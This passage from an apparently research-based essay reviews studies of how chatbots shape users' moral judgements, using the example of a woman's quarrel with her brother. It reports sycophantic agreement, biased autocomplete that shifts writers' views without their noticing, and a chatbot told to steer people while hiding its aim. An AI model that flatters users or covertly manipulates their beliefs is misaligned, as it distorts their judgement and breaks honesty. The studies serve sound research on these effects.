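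In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, by contrast, participants rated the more sycophantic of two chatbots slightly less useful (by 0.07 on a five-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, although that difference could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, but they give no sign that users want more agreement than they already get.

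The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies offered people different alternatives. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing AI with one that condemned the user, and Rathje and colleagues with one that challenged the user's beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra agreement with the ordinary amount, and the ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's leaning. People apparently like some agreement, but only up to a limit. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public complaints that it was too sycophantic. If preferences do have such a limit, competition between companies should keep sycophancy near it, which would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend since 2024. That is some reassurance that chatbots won't keep getting more flattering, but it gives companies no reason to make them impartial.

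### Does siding with users entrench them?

The live chats don't fully support Cheng and colleagues' description of the agreeing AI as distorting people's judgement. The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral AI or to no AI, and it didn't collect ratings before the conversation. The one-point gap in felt rightness could therefore mean that agreement raised it, that criticism lowered it, or both. In Rathje and colleagues' data, which include a control group, agreement and disagreement each account for about half of the gap in extremity. If personal quarrels worked the same way, the agreeing chatbot would have raised felt rightness by roughly half a point out of seven. Nobody has tested this directly, and a neutral comparison is difficult to build because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval in Cheng and colleagues' research.

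It is also unclear who was mistaken. The imagined quarrels have a benchmark, since the forum had judged the writer to be at fault in all four, though the researchers had picked cases on which GPT-4o disagreed. The live chats have none, because Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose kinds of conflict in which reasonable arguments could support either side. The critical chatbot still told everyone in its group that they had been in the wrong. Some of them had presumably behaved well and came away more willing to apologise when they had nothing to apologise for. As with other arbitrary assignments, the gap between the groups does not show which group ended up further from the truth.

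Participants may even have responded reasonably to what they knew, like the simulated users who wrongly took their chatbot to be impartial. The researchers had fixed the chatbot's opinion in advance, so it carried no information about the case. A consumer chatbot differs in degree, because its opinion depends partly on what the user reports. Cheng and colleagues checked how closely their agreeing chatbot resembled commercial ones by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue. Both endorsed users about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. But after the first exchange, those conversations already contained the experimental chatbot's replies, which may have made the commercial models more likely to endorse the user too.

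These experiments cover two of the four measurements that bear on entrenchment. Rathje and colleagues measured extremity and certainty. Cheng and colleagues measured how right people felt, which they describe as conviction but which is a position on a scale. Both teams measured these straight after the conversation, and neither then gave participants a counter-argument, so the results don't show whether the changes last or make people harder to correct. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a newer study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues that looks beyond a single conversation. According to that study's title, sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. This finding concerns how people feel about talking to others, not whether they keep a mistaken view.

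Even so, the fall in willingness to repair a relationship raises a worry about entrenchment. Part of the fall follows from the first finding, since someone who thinks she did nothing wrong sees less need to apologise or change. But one of the three questions was about doing something to make things better, which a person can want to do without being at fault. The woman would probably do that by ringing her brother, and if an agreeing chatbot makes her less likely to call, she may never hear what would have corrected her.

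## When the AI supplies the words or the verdict

In most of the cases so far, the chatbot strengthened a view the user already held. AI can also introduce a conclusion that the user later treats as her own. Suppose the woman decides to write to her brother after all, in an e-mail program with AI autocomplete. She types "I didn't call you because", and the program suggests "you made it clear that these decisions were up to me". It reads well, so she accepts it. She hadn't thought this a minute earlier, and her brother may never have made that clear, but the claim is now in an e-mail signed with her name.

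### Biased autocomplete

Suggestions like this can change what writers believe, as Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second used an editor in which GPT-3.5, instructed to favour the tests, suggested phrases of about 24 words, which writers could accept by pressing tab. A third read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without autocomplete.

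People with autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. This difference matters for entrenchment because a new argument can be a good reason to change one's mind, but it is no better when it appears as a suggested end to one's own sentence. So autocomplete's extra influence has no obvious justification, although some of it may come from people paying more attention to text that appears while they write.

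The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI added that the death penalty should be illegal because the Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Opinions shifted towards the AI's side but did not change in the control group.

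About three quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the AI had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Writers can know that a source is biased without knowing which of their thoughts came from it. Warning labels about sycophancy failed in much the same way.

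The experiments were not designed to show why writing with the AI changes opinions. In Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), Williams-Ceci lists three possibilities. Writers may adjust their opinions to relieve cognitive dissonance. They may infer their opinions from what they have written, as people seem to do in the choice-blindness experiments. Or arguments for the AI's side may come to mind more easily afterwards. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions. The first two explanations can account for that only if these people put the AI's points into their own words. If they did, they may also have found those points more convincing, as people tend to with arguments they have produced themselves.

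In an earlier experiment with a similar result, Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

All these studies measured opinions shortly after the writing, so the shift may fade. They also dealt with public questions, on which some participants probably had no firm view. The woman knows her brother far better than most people know about fracking, so she should find it easier to reject a false sentence about him. However, the program's sentence is a claim about what he meant, and people are often unsure about that even in their own families.

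### Chatbots with a moral outlook

A chatbot can also argue for a whole approach to morality. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Pengzhao Lyu and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from rules, such as a ban on using people as a means, and one that reasoned from consequences. Participants first judged twenty dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with the chatbot they were assigned and then judged it again. After another two weeks, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

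Someone who approves of killing one person to save five may care a great deal about the outcome, or may just object less than others to killing. To separate these, Lyu and colleagues used a method by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules and consequences point in different directions. In the other ten a similar act does too little good to justify it on either view. If *a* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the second set, and *b* the share she rejects in the first, then

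U = a − b

D = b / (1 − U)

U, her outcome-based inclination, is how much a better outcome changes her answer. D, her rule-based inclination, is how often she rejects harm when the outcome has not settled the matter for her. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts that do little good and five of the ten that do a lot has a U of 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4, and a D of 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

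Each chatbot raised the inclination it had been built to express and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, users of the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination than users of the outcome-based chatbot, who scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The paper describes this as slight decay, but the first difference had shrunk by about two fifths.

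These are large effects for a few conversations, though the design makes their persistence hard to interpret. Participants saw the same twenty dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered the verdicts they reached with the chatbot. That would still be a lasting influence on those cases, but weaker evidence that their general outlook had changed. About a fifth of the recruits dropped out. The study also had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

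Lyu and colleagues added a group with no chatbot in a second experiment, which had 274 American participants and no follow-up. Compared with that group, people who used the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rule-based inclination and 0.75 lower on outcome-based inclination. People who used the outcome-based chatbot scored 0.67 higher on outcome-based inclination.

Everyone then rated eleven policies that a local government might adopt, which the chatbots had not been built to discuss. They included freedom to choose abortion, a ban on private gun ownership, and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot, by strengthening rule-based inclinations, made people less willing to vote for all eleven. The largest estimated drop, for abortion, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot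 had no such effect. Because the list mixes causes of the left and the right, the drop looks more like a reluctance to approve anything that might break a moral rule than a political shift.

These estimates call for some caution because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not the inclinations, so something else about the conversations could have influenced people's views on policy. If the estimates are right, a user who talks through one quarrel with a chatbot could apply its outlook to questions she never discusses with it.

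### Steering people with questions

The rule-based and outcome-based chatbots openly argued for their side. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, worked much more like a Socratic assistant. Its instructions described it as an empathetic and neutral ethics coach. It was to ask people for their reasons, raise further considerations through questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was meant to move them.

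The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who did her job badly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one with this chatbot for five minutes. The steering chatbot encouraged leniency if a participant had rated the act above 5 and strictness if they had rated it below 5. After rating the other four acts, participants chatted with a second chatbot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The table gives the average ratings.

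| Acts | People | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed, chatbot encouraged leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Discussed, chatbot encouraged strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Not discussed | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Regression to the mean could explain part of this pattern. Moods and slips affect any single rating, so an unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time, and an unusually low one higher. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how they would have tended to move anyway. The acts that people did not discuss are a poor comparison as they stand, because they include both high and low ratings, whose movements cancel out. The paper's overall index of persuasion has a similar flaw. It counts movement in the intended direction for the acts people discussed, but only upward movement for the rest.

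Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings. Ratings of neither group changed significantly during the session, while ratings of the discussed acts did, so the immediate effect seems real. Regression would hardly show up within minutes anyway, since people can remember the rating they just gave.

The follow-up is less convincing. Over the two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts also fell (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this to mean that persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference the chatbot had made was shrinking. The checks compare the first ratings with the second, and the second with the third, but testing whether an effect survived requires comparing the first with the third. The paper's claim that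 the effect grew over two weeks is open to the same doubt, because regression to the mean would also produce growth.

This chatbot moved people towards the middle of the scale, so the experiment does not show anyone becoming more extreme. It is still relevant to entrenchment because participants found the steering chatbot no less likeable or convincing than the one that chatted about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of its aim, though they did not ask participants directly. If the woman's assistant asks "Did he ever offer to take a weekend?", she will probably think of her brother's failings, whereas "Did you ever ask him to?" may lead her to think of her own. Both questions are reasonable, and she would need to see many of the assistant's questions before she could tell whether it favoured one side.

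### Following advice without needing the reasons

Someone who adopts an AI's conclusion because its reasons convinced her has at least gained those reasons. If she adopts it because the AI said so, her confidence should depend on how reliable the AI is. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies designed to find out which happens. They used everyday dilemmas that set self-interest against concern for others. In one, a person has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

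In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some always got advice for the selfish option and others for the altruistic one. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI. Because everyone received advice, the study can't show whether the selfish advice, the altruistic advice or both changed people's answers.

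The second study recorded 490 people's answers to dilemmas, then let them try a chatbot called AdviceAI. Half got useful replies and the rest got silly ones. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, the reply was about daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version's advice at 38 and the silly version's at −33. Everyone then received sensible advice, presented as coming from the same chatbot, on a dilemma they had already answered. Their answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction, and tended to move toward the advice. People who had seen the silly replies followed the advice about as much as those who had seen the useful ones.

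A natural explanation is that people judged the arguments on their merits, regardless of their source. The third study tested this by giving 663 people selfish advice. One group received the same plausible reasons as before. Another received a recommendation without reasons, lengthened with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group received absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for too little.

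The bare recommendation made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. The absurd reasons backfired, making answers about 7 points less selfish, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if nothing looks wrong. They add that Krügel and colleagues independently found that a justification also did not make advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone.

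This does not prove that arguments are irrelevant, for two reasons. First, judging by the paper's averages, the advice with good reasons seems to have moved people by about 10 points, so reasons may have helped a little, but not enough for the study to detect. Second, the main reason to choose the selfish option is that it brings in another $100, which the bare recommendation made plain, so participants may have supplied the argument themselves. Some may have wanted the money and taken the advice as permission, which would fit with the larger effect of selfish advice in the second study.

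Even so, the results suggest that users are poorly protected against plausible mistakes. Their check worked in the case of sentient laptops, but a chatbot that is wrong about what siblings owe each other will normally sound as sensible as one that is right. And if people follow an adviser just as readily after watching it fail, then its reliability doesn't determine whether they follow it, even though reliability is what would justify doing so.

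Distrust of AI doesn't seem to help much either. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that participants in four studies by Myers and Everett, with more than 2,600 people, trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) also reports lower trust in AI among 6,896 people in 12 countries, but they still tended to adjust their judgements towards its advice. If the woman says she would never let a machine tell her right from wrong, that is weak evidence that it hasn't influenced her.

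### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People without advice sometimes decide that they don't know enough to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult the AI.

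In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3% of the time. Across the conditions that did not pay for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, people without the AI were well calibrated on average, rating their confidence at 30 out of 100 and getting 28% of the answers right. People with the AI rated their confidence at 76 and got 10% right.

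People asked the AI less often and got more answers right when they gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. But they still declined to answer only 8% of the time or less with the AI, compared with 21 to 41% without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as it does in many search engines. Without the ten-cent incentives, 35% of answers in that experiment were "I don't know" among people who saw no advice, compared with 1% among people who did.

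Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. They may have been used to chatbots that answer factual questions correctly, and several newer models the researchers tried often got most of these questions right. Trusting the AI may therefore have been reasonable. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

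Nobody has run the same experiment on moral questions, and the size of the effect may be different there. Participants had no stake in a football kit and often no idea of the answer, whereas the woman has an opinion and a reason to defend it. But suspending judgement may be more valuable in her case, because her most accurate answer is perhaps that she can't tell whether she wronged her brother until she has spoken to him.

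### Why the verdict may be wrong

Accepting an AI's moral verdict is more worrying because the verdict can reflect the model's biases rather than the facts of the case. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas and found two biases. The models preferred doing nothing to acting even more than people do, a tendency called omission bias. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reversed. A "no" clears the woman if she asks "Was it wrong to move her without telling him?" but condemns her if she asks "Was it acceptable to move her without telling him?" Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the later stage of training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

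If these biases extend to advice about family quarrels, both would push a model towards "no" on the question that matters most here, "Should I ring my brother and apologise?" One bias favours answering "no", and the other favours leaving things alone. But companies have since replaced the models in that study, and newer ones may not share the biases.

The form of a request can change a model's verdict even when the content stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold forum dilemmas from other points of view and also varied how they asked four models for a judgement, for example by having them explain before giving the verdict instead of after it. Different structured versions of the request produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, and a model gave the same verdict across all three formats in 35.7% of cases. Some of this inconsistency is measurement error, since one format produced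 free-form advice that another model had to sort into five verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of that advice agreed on only 66% of it, but they agreed on 89% when they only had to decide whether the advice blamed the narrator. The models' broad verdicts are therefore easier to compare than the finer ones.

Small additions to a story also changed the models' verdicts, sometimes against the narrator. The models blamed a narrator more when she mentioned that most people blamed her, and often when she added that she didn't think she had done anything wrong. So the verdict the woman receives may depend on whether she mentions her aunt's opinion, or on how defensive she sounds.

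She could easily miss this. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models an identical story several times, a model's verdict changed in only 4 to 13% of cases. If she pastes in the same account again to make sure, she will probably get the same answer and may take it as confirmation. Verdicts that blamed nobody were the most likely to change, and those are presumably the cases where a user has most reason to want a second opinion.

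### Scripts and verdicts in real conversations

In most of the experiments where an AI changed people's moral or political views, the researchers had slanted the AI or told it which side to argue, and in all of them the researchers chose the question. Real conversations show what users ask for unprompted. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users seldom handed over moral judgement systematically, but they also described milder patterns closer to the woman's situation. Claude sometimes gave definitive moral judgements about people who were not part of the conversation. It also wrote complete personal messages on value-laden matters, which users appeared to send word for word.

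A script of this kind combines the influences the experiments tested separately. If the woman asks for a message to her brother, the chatbot has to decide whether the message should apologise, explain or accuse, so it gives a verdict she didn't ask for. She then reads that verdict in the first person, and sending the message commits her to it in front of the one person who knows the other side. She would probably edit a message that felt wrong, but the studies of advice suggest she would look mainly for obvious faults, and a well-written message that blames her brother a little too much has none. Researchers can't tell from chat logs whether people come to believe the messages they send, because the logs end when the user copies the text.

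## What happens when the AI argues against the user

Suppose the woman's chatbot objects instead of agreeing. It points out that three weeks passed between her choosing the care home and moving her mother there, and that a call to her brother would have taken ten minutes. She may think again and become less sure that she did nothing wrong. She may dismiss the objection because she thinks a machine knows nothing about her family, and stay at 60%. Or she may answer it to her own satisfaction and become surer as a result. If the objection was good, dismissing it leaves her mistake uncorrected, and becoming surer makes the mistake harder to correct.

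A study that records only whether people change sides would treat a woman who fell from 60% to 52% the same as a woman who rose to 85%. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured both whether its 304 participants switched sides and how their conviction changed.

### Becoming surer by resisting

Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty (2002) found that a failed attempt at persuasion can leave people more certain of their original view. *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, 2023) describes their experiments, in which participants had to argue against a message they disagreed with. In one experiment, some participants believed the message's reasons were compelling and others believed they were weak. In another, the reasons actually differed in strength. Attitudes ended up about the same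 either way, but people who had argued against a compelling message were more certain of theirs. Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people who notice they have resisted a strong attack infer that their view is likely to be right, but infer little from resisting a weak one.

Resisting a message can make people more certain of their view, but only if they notice that they have resisted. In follow-up experiments, certainty rose mainly among those who had thought carefully about the message, and only when the message came from an expert source.

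A user who can answer all of an AI's objections can be justified in becoming more confident. Suppose the woman starts out 60% confident that she did not wrong her brother, which is odds of 1.5. Suppose also that a well-informed critic would find an objection she can't answer 80% of the time if she did wrong him, and 40% of the time if she did not. If she is stuck for an answer, her odds of being in the right fall to 1.5 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.75, or 43%. If she can answer everything, they rise to 1.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 4.5, or 82%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average is still 60%, so she is entitled to the extra confidence if she can answer everything.

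Answering the chatbot's objections doesn't entitle the user to more confidence in her view if she would have been satisfied with her answer to any objection, because then her view was bound to survive. Answering a critic who lacks the relevant facts doesn't help much either. The chatbot has only her account, so it may never raise the objection her brother would make.

Blankenship and colleagues showed that false feedback can make people feel they have won an argument. In their first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against the tests. Half the students expected the strongest arguments on that side and half the weakest, but everyone read the same ones. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer appeared to analyse them and gave every student nine out of ten, either for supporting their own opinion or for refuting the message.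 The second experiment did the same with 287 students and a proposal that students should work for their university. The table gives the students' average certainty on a nine-point scale.

| What the computer told students about their thoughts | "Weakest" arguments | "Strongest" arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Drug tests: they support your opinion | 6.66 | 6.53 |
| Drug tests: they refute the message | 6.12 | 7.01 |
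| University work: they support your opinion | 6.62 | 6.58 |
| University work: they refute the message | 6.38 | 6.93 |

The label affected certainty only among students who believed they had refuted the message. Neither the label nor the invented score had any bearing on drug tests, so the difference in certainty was unjustified. The experiments had no group that read nothing, so it is less clear that a strong attack raised certainty. Part of the difference comes from the low certainty of students who thought they had refuted weak arguments. In the second experiment, the difference also seemed to be more in how clearly students knew their own opinion than in how correct they thought it was.

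Students who thought they had refuted strong arguments were also more willing to act on their opinion by signing a petition, speaking in public or talking to someone who disagreed (6.61 against 5.78). The researchers combined these into one score, so it doesn't show whether willingness to talk to someone who disagreed rose too. If it did, extra certainty could have a benefit, since a woman who feels sure of her view may be more willing to call a brother who disagrees with her.

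### Assigned and genuine dissent

A user who wants criticism can ask a chatbot to play devil's advocate, someone who argues against a view because they have been asked to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that devil's advocacy works, and described her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants all favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from the other three members were pre-programmed. Two of these members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for it in the same words as an assigned devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts. Those who had faced sincere dissent produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both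 sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one who disagreed with the position she argued, and one who agreed with it. After groups discussed a management problem, the researchers counted and graded the solutions participants proposed. Only sincere dissent led to more and better solutions. Even an advocate known to believe her arguments had no such effect when the experimenter had asked her to make them.

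These experiments do not establish that a devil's advocate does harm. In the first, Nemeth compares the defensive thoughts of people who faced a devil's advocate with those of people who faced sincere dissent, but not with those of people who faced no dissent. In the second, the devil's advocates made no significant difference. She also did not measure whether anyone became more certain of their view. Still, people who think up arguments for their own side tend to move towards it, so a challenge that mainly prompts people to defend their view could plausibly entrench them.

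Nemeth suggests that people treat a devil's advocate differently because they can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. Recent experiments with AI make this explanation doubtful. In *From People to Prompts* (2026), Geoff Tomaino describes conversations in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they disagreed less openly, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were persuaded more. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind. When he and his co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's persuasive advantage shrank.

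An opponent who won't change position thus seems to make people defend their views in one setting and listen in the other. This may be because people listen more when they think the opponent is sincere. Nemeth's participants knew that the devil's advocate was following instructions, while Tomaino's presumably did not know this about the AI. If so, users would consider a chatbot's objection more fairly when it was unprompted than when they had asked for it. This is a guess, since neither set of experiments compared the two.

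### Backfire and dismissal

Some researchers feared a stronger reaction, the backfire effect, in which contrary evidence moves people further towards the view it contradicts. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested more than 10,000 participants on 52 political issues where they thought it might occur, and found no factual correction that produced it. This result fits the evidence that mixed studies of the death penalty do not push supporters and opponents apart. It is also compatible with Tormala and Petty's finding, since their participants kept the same position and only became surer of it. It does not show how people react to moral criticism, which rarely depends on a single fact.

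Chatbots that argue against people's political views have not generally backfired either. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 American adults chat about subjects such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. One chatbot gave counter-arguments firmly and directly, another gave them while accepting other views and asking questions, and a third talked about a non-political subject. People who received counter-arguments held less extreme views afterwards. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that disagreed with people also made them less extreme and less certain.

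Disagreement may have less effect when the question is personal. In an experiment by Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026), with 482 participants, an AI that agreed with people's choice in an interpersonal dilemma made them more confident in it. An AI that disagreed did not significantly lower their confidence, though the study could have missed a small drop, and participants found it more machine-like. If agreement raises confidence and disagreement does not lower it, a user who hears equal amounts of both will predictably become more confident. That would violate the martingale property, which holds for anyone responding only to evidence.

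Seeing an objector as a machine also gives people an excuse to ignore it. *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, an article from the French business school IÉSEG, describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss a contradictory AI suggestion when events matched their expectations, often assuming the AI had malfunctioned. People may also trust an opposing chatbot less. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 4.56 in a chatbot that opposed participants, 5.17 in one that reinforced their views and 5.49 in a balanced one. Some participants found the opposing chatbot rigid and its position inconsistent.

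Dismissing the chatbot's objection probably harms a user's judgement less than answering it to her own satisfaction. People who resisted a source without expertise became no more certain of their views, so a user who dismisses the chatbot as faulty should keep her view without holding it more firmly. The more highly she thinks of the chatbot, the more she can learn from its objection, but the more confidence she will also gain from having answered it.

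### Counter-arguments about a runaway trolley

People can change their moral judgements when challenged. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, either by diverting a trolley with a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing a case against it from five perspectives. They read the text aloud and answered again.

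| Dilemma | Younger adults who reversed | Older adults who reversed | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.21% | 39.19% | 32.31% |
| Footbridge | 32.14% | 40.54% | 36.92% |

The difference in reversals between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although older people's ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, the older people who reversed scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that they relied on the AI's argument to avoid some hard thinking. But only nine of the 74 older participants had ever used a chatbot, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones, so novelty or respect for an unfamiliar technology may have contributed.

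In both dilemmas, people who found their first judgement difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in that judgement were also more likely to do so. Trust in AI did not predict who reversed. People therefore seem to have been most open to correction when they had the most reason to be, at least by their own assessment.

A third is a lot of reversals for one page of text, but the figure overstates the counter-argument's effect. A move from 4 to 3 counts as a reversal, and some people would have made that move if simply asked twice. The study had no group that answered again without a counter-argument. Participants may also have felt that the experimenter was hinting their answer was wrong by repeating it and then showing them an AI arguing against it. Tamura and colleagues evidently saw this risk, because they told participants afterwards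 that the AI had not judged them mistaken.

The study also had no human critic, so it can't show that coming from an AI made the arguments any more persuasive. Tamura and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. But a more recent paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, from laypeople to highly skilled ones, in 18,978 conversations and found that the AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

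Changing a user's mind does not necessarily correct a mistake, though. The AI in the trolley study argued against whatever answer each participant gave, so if either answer is right, some of those who changed their minds moved away from it. The experiment does show that many people do not hold their verdicts on such cases firmly.

### Defending one's own side against an AI

The woman would reply to the objection as well as read it, and research on self-persuasion gives some reason to fear that defending her view would harden it. Classroom studies of debate likewise tend to support having students argue against their own position. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advice holds when the opponent is an AI.

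The researchers recruited 527 American Republicans and Democrats, supposedly to collect opinions for training AI. Of these, 469 talked to GPT-5.1 about postal voting, health policy, trade unions or oil drilling. Participants imagined that the chatbot was an outspoken acquaintance at a party. It opened with a provocative remark, and they had to argue the opposite side, which meant defending their own view for some and arguing against it for others. The chatbot tried to win in half the conversations and looked for common ground in the other half. Some participants were offered a £1 bonus for changing the chatbot's mind or showing it its blind spots. The conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

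The researchers expected people who argued against their own view to soften more towards their opponents, but the opposite happened. The table gives differences in standard deviations. A positive number means the group named first moved further towards the other side, felt less divided from it, or understood it better.

| Comparison | Opinion on the issue | Feelings about the two sides | Understanding of the other side |
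|---|---|---|---|
| Own view with AI, against opposite view with AI | 0.20 | 0.21 | Higher, but could be chance (p = 0.053) |
| Own view with AI, against own view in an essay | 0.43 | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | 0.74 |
| Opposite view with AI, against opposite view in an essay | No reliable difference | No reliable difference (p = 0.681) | −0.53 |

The result apparently arose because participants were influenced more by what they heard than by what they said. The AI always took the side they were not arguing, so people who defended their own view heard a fluent case against it, while people who argued against their own view heard a fluent defence of it. Zhu and colleagues think the AI's eloquent support discouraged the second group from reconsidering, which would explain why they understood the other side less well than people who had made the same case alone.

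In the experiment, any effect of defending one's view was too weak to cancel out a capable opponent's arguments. Defending a view could still be harmful in itself. If a chatbot offered the woman no such opposition, her own defence would be the only influence on her.

People defending their own view softened even after a combative debate, though Zhu and colleagues had also predicted that the debate would backfire by making them fend off every challenge. The gap between how these participants saw their own side and how they saw their opponents shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and by 0.27 after a friendlier discussion. Tone made a difference only for people arguing against their own view, who softened more in a discussion than in a debate.

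### A delayed gain in empathy

Arguing the opposite side may have had a delayed benefit. Two weeks later, 350 of the original participants returned and did the same kind of task on a new topic. Those who had argued against their own view with the AI now rated themselves as slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives, by 0.58 points on a standard questionnaire (0.17 standard deviations), although neither session alone had produced such a change. Those who had defended their own view gained 0.44 points during the first session and nothing further.

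Zhu and colleagues compare this to the sleeper effect, in which people at first discount a persuasive message but later forget why. Here, participants would at first discount the arguments they had worked out themselves because the AI skilfully defended what they already believed. If they forgot the AI's defence sooner than their own arguments, those arguments could gain influence over time.

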